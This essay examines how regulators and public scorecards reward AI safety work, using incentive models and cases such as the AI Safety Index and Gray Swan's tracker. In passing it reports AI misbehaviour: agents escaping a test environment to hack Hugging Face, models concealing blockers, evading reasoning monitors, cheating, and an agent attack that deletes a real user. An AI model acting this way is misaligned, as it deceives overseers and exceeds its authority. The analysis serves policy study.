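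The proofs matter less for rewards than they first appear to, because they concern certification, and a metric only needs to rise when the developer does useful work. The regulator cannot pay for a guarantee that a model will never lie, but it can use a deception test to reward repairs.

A bigger obstacle is that nobody can safely put a very advanced AI system in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Researchers instead study proxies, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberate flaws, and then judge what the results imply for the system they care about. They also have to combine many results that may share the same mistaken assumption, and decide which lines of research deserve more resources.

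Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If expert graders tend to make the same mistakes, averaging their marks won't remove the error, and a reward based on those marks will favour research that looks convincing. Other sciences often correct such errors through later experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, researchers might discover the error only after a dangerous system has been released.

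Some harms also fall outside any one company's scores. Großmann argues that individually aligned AI systems can still cause harm by interacting with one another and with institutions. A developer could study these harms, but tests of its own model would not measure the benefit.

Research on model internals seems to belong to a different group, where the problem is mainly that good tests do not exist yet. A regulator could plant flaws in models and score methods by how many they find. That would reward research close to producing a usable tool but would miss early work whose use nobody can foresee. Where tests exist, progress can be quick. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can score, and warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

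Automation of this kind could divert more effort from unmeasured research. If AI tools let a developer gain more points per unit of effort on measured tasks, the marginal reward for that effort rises. In the example with a single metric paid at 10, a rise of just over 6% would lead the developer to stop unmeasured research entirely. The regulator would have to lower the metric's weight as the tools improved, or hope that the tools sped up unmeasured research equally.

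### More tools, more to test

Even the measurable share of safety may shrink as AI systems become more complicated. Wang and Huang, whose model describes how an AI system divides effort among qualities of its output, add a count of the qualities that evaluators would have to cover. Each tool that the system can use, such as a web browser or a payment service, adds at least one quality. Some pairs of tools add another, because the system can use each tool correctly and still combine them badly. With $T$ tools, the number of qualities is at least

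$$T + a\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2},$$

where $a$ is the share of pairs that interact. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang assume that each quality costs at least a fixed amount to evaluate and that the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that square. It follows that the share of qualities covered falls towards zero.

Suppose every pair of tools interacts and evaluators can run five tests per tool. With 10 tools, 50 tests cover 91% of the 55 qualities, but with 100 tools, 500 tests cover 10% of the 5,050 qualities.

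The arithmetic is sound, but the budget assumption is a judgement about practice. Wang and Huang defend it by noting that adding a tool takes little work, whereas testing it with every existing tool takes much more. The model does not account for AI systems that write tests, which could reduce the work each test takes. It does let effort on covered qualities benefit some uncovered ones, which would reduce the neglect but not end it.

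Wang and Huang argue that one overall score cannot solve the problem, because it gives the system only one dimension of feedback. Under the congruity index, however, one score is enough if every quality raises it in proportion to that quality's value, but nobody knows how to build such a score for a complex system.

They also conclude that distortion grows as coverage shrinks. Their proof relies on an earlier proposition that does not establish this, and in their model the opposite can happen. Suppose all qualities are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the evaluator rewards covered qualities at their true value, and evaluation drives half of the system's behaviour ($\lambda = 0.5$). If evaluation covers half of the qualities, each uncovered one gets 40% of its ideal effort. If it covers only a tenth, each uncovered one gets 77%. With no evaluation at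 all, the system would divide its effort ideally, because its total effort is fixed and no reward would pull any of it away. Paying nothing protected the contractor's unmeasured work for much the same reason.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that, beyond some level of ability, a system may put effort into making its output harder to evaluate. They have a partial argument for this but no complete proof.

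The count of qualities also applies to regulators, since they would have to test the same systems. The results about behaviour apply less directly to developers. A developer can hire more people, so its total effort is not fixed, and it may care much more about some of the unmeasured qualities than others. When metrics cover few of the qualities, more of the outcome therefore depends on the developer's own motives.

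### Requiring the work

A regulator that cannot measure the result of research may still be able to require the effort. In the three-task example with rewards of 10 and 10, if the developer must do 3 units of research on internals, it does 4.22 units of each measured task. Total measured work falls by 2.67 units, about as much as when the regulator cuts both rewards to 9, but the regulator gets 3 units of research instead of 1.73. It gets those 3 units whether the developer's motive to do the research is worth 8.5 or nothing. The requirement lowers the developer's return after costs only slightly, from 55.6 to 53.1.

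In practice, the regulator would have to express the requirement as a number of researchers, a sum of money or a share of computing power. These all measure inputs, and a developer can meet the requirement with its least experienced staff, with chips that would otherwise stand idle, or by relabelling product work as safety research. A minimum share of computing power is also hard to audit.

An input requirement therefore works best at a company whose researchers already want to do the work and lack only time and computing power. If the researchers lack that motivation, it may produce reports that nobody uses. Auditors who talk to the researchers could probably distinguish the two cases when the difference is extreme, though they could not measure it reliably.

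### Separate teams and institutions

Employers can also give hard-to-measure and easy-to-measure work to different people. Holmström and Milgrom model two identical workers who share many small tasks, and find that the employer should make only one worker responsible for each task. If the workers put in different amounts of effort, the harder-to-measure tasks should go to the one who puts in less, and the easier-to-measure tasks to the other (Proposition 6).

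The reason is the equal-compensation principle. If one of a worker's tasks has a noisy metric, a strong reward on it makes the worker's pay depend heavily on luck, while a weak reward leads the worker to neglect it. If the tasks are split into separate jobs, the employer can reward the easily measured tasks strongly and the others weakly. Proposition 7 shows that this unequal arrangement is best even though the workers start out identical.

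In the three-task example, a separate research group with its own staff, the same cost function and a motive worth 8.5 would do 8.5 units of research, whatever the developer earned for its test scores. The group could work in a university, a public institute or a protected part of the company. It would need its own funding, so this arrangement would increase spending as well as divide the labour better.

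Separation between teams inside a company is easily undone if senior managers can still move people and chips between them. The managers can then divert resources as before when they set next year's research budget. A protected budget would help, but the regulator would have to watch for a company that keeps the budget and moves its best people elsewhere.

Some tasks cannot be separated. Holmström and Milgrom concede that a worker who produces goods can always trade care for speed, and that their model exaggerates the freedom to group tasks. Training an AI model carefully is similar, because the people who do it make many small choices that affect both its scores and its unmeasured safety. An outside institute can study the finished model if the company gives it access, but it cannot make those choices for the company.

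Liability for harm and expert judgement of a developer's research could each reward some work that no metric captures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes backing that liability with compulsory insurance.

### Leaders who favour the neglected work

*Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models a manager who divides a fixed resource between two uses, one with a good performance measure and one with a poor one. The manager knows more than the owners about where the resource would do the most good. Strong rewards make the manager act on that knowledge, but also to favour the use with the better measure. The owners can correct this bias by hiring a manager who personally prefers the other use.

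With every source of variation set to the same size, the best manager's preferred share for the well-measured use differs from the owners' by

$$\frac{\rho_2 - \rho_1}{3c + k}.$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the correlations between measured and real performance on the well-measured and poorly measured uses, and $c$ and $k$ are the costs to the manager and the owners of departing from the division each prefers. Suppose both costs are 1, the correlations are 0.9 and 0.3, and the owners prefer an even split. The rewards would lead a manager who shared that preference to give 60% to the well-measured use on average. Under the formula, the best manager for the owners is one who would prefer to give it only 35%. With that manager, the owners can raise the reward on the good measure from 0.35 to 0.375 and lower the reward on the poor one from 0.25 to 0.225, and the average division is even.

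With a biased leader, the principal can therefore offer stronger rewards where measurement is good, whereas the zero-reward result requires weakening them. Chaigneau and Sahuguet attribute the difference partly to their setting, in which the manager makes a single decision about resources and the owners cannot split that decision between two people. The chief executive of an AI company who allocates computing power between products and research is in a similar position.

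The advantage of a biased manager disappears if the manager has no private knowledge, if both measures are perfect, or if neither measure is related to real performance. The owners should then hire someone who shares their preferences. In the model, each use also has some performance measure, however poor. If safety research had no measure, the tilt would probably be larger and the argument for a biased leader stronger, but Chaigneau and Sahuguet do not analyse that situation.

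More leaders of this kind would not always be better. In one of the paper's numerical examples, total welfare falls by 3.45% when the pool of managers shifts towards environmental and social goals, because most firms end up with managers less suited to their needs. Similarly, an AI company led by someone who cared only about long-term research might neglect ordinary refusal training.

The larger difficulty for a regulator is that a company's board chooses the leader, and the model predicts that it will choose one who corrects the division for the owners' purposes. If the owners want less safety research than the public does, their ideal leader will too. A regulator could require a senior safety officer with control over part of the computing budget, or ask for a say in that appointment. It would still have to rely on its judgement of a person's convictions, which candidates would have an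 incentive to exaggerate.

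## How present AI scorecards and rules reward safety work

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to reward AI developers for a weighted alignment score. Governments require developers to do certain tasks, and private organisations do most of the public scoring. The real cases closest to the schemes in the two-task example are therefore public scorecards, which offer developers a better reputation instead of money or a licence.

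In 2024, regulators were not moving towards such a score either. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) identified four dominant proposals for regulating AI in the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. A licence could require a minimum score, but none of the four proposals rewards each further point. A government might also use a score without publishing it. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models and is not releasing it. Because the framework is described as evaluating capabilities, it is probably not an alignment score.

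### What the scorecards and rules reward

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts grade the domains they know best, from A+ (4.3 points) down to F (0). A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

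Few of the indicators measure how a model behaves. Four use benchmark scores, while many of the others depend on documents, such as a published safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute intends the index to create "reputational pressure" because competition may reward profits over safety. The index could also affect sales. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes it as more useful for judging how suppliers govern themselves than for ranking their products.

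The index doesn't require a minimum grade in each domain. Meta got an F for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and still earned a D+ overall. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. No company is near the scale's maximum.

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker scores models rather than companies, using 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Most of the displayed results are failure rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, and attackers seeking its help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of success per attempt. Gray Swan publishes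 each result separately, with no overall grade, floor or cap, although a model that never fails a test cannot improve on it. The tracker is meant to help developers set shared safety standards and businesses judge the risk of using a particular model, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code commits signatories to writing a safety framework, assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

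California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

| Instrument | What it assesses | How results combine | Gain from a better result | Safety work it leaves unrewarded |
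|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Documents, published research, benchmark scores, incidents | Average of six domains | Reputation, perhaps sales | Unpublished research, protection of model files from theft |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Model behaviour on private tests | Each result stands alone | Reputation, perhaps sales | Research and company practices that change no test result |
| EU code of practice | Whether a signatory keeps its commitments | Each commitment applies separately | Easier proof of compliance | Work beyond the commitments |
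| California and New York laws | Frameworks, disclosures, incident reports | Each duty applies separately | No fine | Work beyond the legal duties |

A developer that fulfils a legal duty gains nothing from the regulator by exceeding it. The developer also partly chooses how demanding that duty is, because it writes its own safety framework. Under the California law, a developer can be fined for breaking an ambitious promise, and a modest promise is easier to keep.

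The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. One would expect such gaps under rules that make it easier to check whether a framework exists than whether it is any good, though the companies may have had other reasons for being vague.

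The institute also notes that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address strategy for existential risk, the domain where companies score worst. The lack of a legal reward may be part of the reason, but developing such a strategy is also harder than publishing a whistleblowing policy, and the grades do not show how much each factor contributes.

### The cheapest way to gain a grade

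The calculation below analyzes the incentives that the index's rules imply. There is no evidence that any company has used it to plan its work.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so we will suppose that reviewers grade every indicator on the same scale and average the results.

| Domain | Indicators | Share of overall score per indicator | Overall gain from raising one indicator from F to A |
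|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks; existential safety; governance and accountability | 4 in each | 4.2% | 0.17 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | 2.8% | 0.11 |
| Current harms | 9 | 1.9% | 0.07 |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1.7% | 0.07 |

xAI scored 0.65, an F, below the 0.7 needed for a D−. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own 35-question survey, which xAI did not. An A on that indicator would have added 0.067 to its overall score and raised it to 0.72, a passing grade, without any change to its models.

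Technical safety research is one of the four indicators for existential safety. To gain the same 0.067 from this indicator, xAI would have to raise its research score by 1.6 points, almost the difference between an F and a C−. That takes a research group, while the survey probably takes a few people a few days. So although the survey has one of the smallest implied weights in the index, it may have the highest marginal reward.

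A company with little to report may also reasonably prefer to leave the form blank, because answering could count against it. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, for example, and honest answers might have confirmed that there wasn't one.

Near a grade boundary, a very small change in score can change the letter grade. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. It would have kept the C+ it earned in the previous edition if half the reviewers in a single domain had graded it one step higher. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B−. The institute publishes scores to two decimal places, so careful readers can see how close the companies were to the next grade, but newspaper headlines usually have room only for the letter.

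A company can raise its score more by improving its safety framework. Raising that whole domain from F to C adds 0.33 to the overall score, four times as much as raising the research indicator from F to C. Good frameworks need risk thresholds and plans for testing, and the people who can write them would often otherwise be building deception tests or studying a model's internals. Work that reviewers cannot see is most at risk of losing staff. The institute says that companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model files, and that its own focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

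Some of this writing would help the neglected work, because a company that commits to a measurable threshold for deception has to develop a way to measure it. The framework and the testing are therefore partly complements.

The equal weights are also an assumption. Reviewers can give research as much weight as they like, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company that doesn't know what will count most has some reason to spread its effort, as under the random weights that Ederer and colleagues propose. But the institute also publishes recommendations for each company, so companies can learn much of what reviewers want. For example, it advises DeepSeek to publish a full safety framework and a whistleblowing policy.

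Expert reviewers can give credit for research that doesn't change any benchmark score, such as published interpretability work. In the 2026 edition, they were sceptical of relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". If companies follow the grades, that judgement could shift effort away from studying model internals, for better or worse.

### How developers have responded

Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. They are also the top five in the ranking. Answering earns credit and gives reviewers more evidence, but companies with better practices are probably also more willing to answer. The order of the middle places could easily depend on the survey. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, and under equal weights the survey alone is worth up to seven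 times that margin.

xAI had answered in earlier editions and stopped in 2026. Its rank fell from fourth to seventh. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, and the institute also credits it with paying outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. These are the clearest movements in either direction. Meta may have been responding to its earlier grade, but the legal deadlines gave it another reason to write a better framework.

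Of the eight companies that were also in the previous edition, one received a higher grade, three received the same grade and four received a lower one. Reputation does not seem to have been a strong enough reward to produce general improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the new edition added a reviewer and two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use, so a company's grade could have fallen even if its conduct had not changed.

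The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios focused on this finding in its report on the index, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some of the companies cited what their competitors might do. A leading company that paused alone would lose far more than it could gain from a slightly better grade, so the scorecard had little chance of preventing companies from weakening these promises.

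Developers value a good alignment score when they can advertise it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls the model of that name its most aligned and reports that it exceeded its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT‑5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

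That is a large improvement on a failure that had done real damage. It also shows that this kind of commercial reward goes to work where the developer chooses the test and a customer can understand the result in one sentence. A year of inconclusive research on why the agents behaved as they did would be much harder to put in a product announcement.

Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have changed anyone's behaviour. Keeping its tests private should make it harder for developers to train directly on the questions, but they could still write similar questions and train on those. The first effects may appear in the tests that get the most publicity.

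### What an average would hide about GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. On most alignment tests, they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

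Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator averaged the scores from ten alignment tests. If the workplace score rose by 6 points, the two scores for reporting obstacles fell by 3 points each and the other seven stayed the same, the average would not change. A regulator that saw only the average would conclude that nothing had happened. With separate scores, it could ask OpenAI about the unreported obstacles and check whether the company's remedy worked. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

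Users also differ in which of the two changes matters more to them, so no single set of weights suits everyone. Someone who checks all of a model's work may care more about improper actions, while someone who reads only the final summary depends on it to mention the missing file.

Other results make even the unchanged scores harder to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, lists OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and was better at evading some monitors that read its reasoning. Both models had also become less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI then adjusted what they refuse. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores mean developers are falling behind, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve. Greater awareness of tests makes this plausible, but the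 published scores cannot show how far behind developers have fallen.

The mixed results describe how finished models behave, not how many people or chips OpenAI assigned to each problem, so they do not prove that OpenAI diverted effort from honest reporting to preventing improper actions. One kind of training can improve one behaviour and damage another even if a company works equally hard on both. OpenAI also says that the new models get better results with fewer output tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. Training for shorter answers might lead a model to leave out details such as a missing file, although OpenAI has not given this as the cause.

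Evidence of diversion would have to connect a change in rewards to a change in effort. An auditor could compare staff assignments and computing use before and after the reward for a metric increased, if the company had kept those records. In this case there was no new regulatory reward. OpenAI also measured and published the result that got worse, which a company that cared only about appearing to improve would be unlikely to do.

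### Separate scores or a single grade

The case for publishing separate scores is that a developer can improve one part of safety at the expense of another. Issues in Science and Technology calls the alternative to a single score "metrics pluralism", in which several measures constrain one another and each covers one part of a system's performance.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, give an example of what one score can miss. A model trained to resist malicious instructions can reject more than 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark, but when tested on attacks that avoided the usual warning signs, such a model carried out the harmful action 78% of the time. One of these attacks asked an agent to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by deleting a real user, which the original model, without the extra training, refused to do.

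Li and Zhao propose reporting three results for an AI agent: whether it completes the task, whether it stays within the authority the user granted, and whether it resists an attacker's instructions. A refusal score mixes the first and third, since an agent that refuses everything resists every attack but completes no work. It also does not measure whether the agent stays within its authority. An agent that needs one folder may finish the job using a tool with access to the whole account, and its refusal score will be the same as if it had used only the folder. Li and Zhao do not count a gain on one result as an improvement if it comes from a loss on another.

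The usual reply is that readers will combine the scores anyway, because regulators want clear thresholds and buyers want to compare products quickly. Coverage of both scorecards supports this. The Future of Life Institute published six grades for each company, and eWeek's headline used the overall one. Gray Swan published no overall grade, so InternetUA's headline used the results on cheating, one of 17 benchmarks. Someone who reads only that headline gives cheating all the weight, which could be worse for balanced effort than an openly weighted average.

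Readers who average the results can easily make mistakes, because the tracker doesn't show the same set of results for every model. When it launched, GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had eight each. The front page displays three failure rates for each Gemini model. They average 6.6% for Neon and 22.1% for Hydrogen, which makes Hydrogen look more than three times as bad. But only one of the three tests, on cheating, is the same for both models, and on that test the rates are 8.0% for Neon and 18.6% for Hydrogen, a ratio of about 2.3. Neon's other two displayed rates are for chemical and biological misuse, while Hydrogen's are for sycophancy and manipulative design.

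A publisher can reduce this problem by running every model on the same core tests and stating which comparisons are valid. It could also publish a combined score and its weights beside the separate results, so that readers who want one number know what it contains. This would bring back some of the incentive to maximize the total. But most readers may use a total anyway, and the publisher has probably thought harder about the weights than they have.

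For a regulator, the choice also depends on how it uses the scores. If it publishes ten results but grants a licence based on their average, developers will work to raise the average. Separate scores balance the incentives only if a poor result on one has its own consequence, such as an inspection or a required repair. Without such consequences, separate scores still help outsiders notice a problem like the missing files, but the developer decides whether fixing it is worth the effort.
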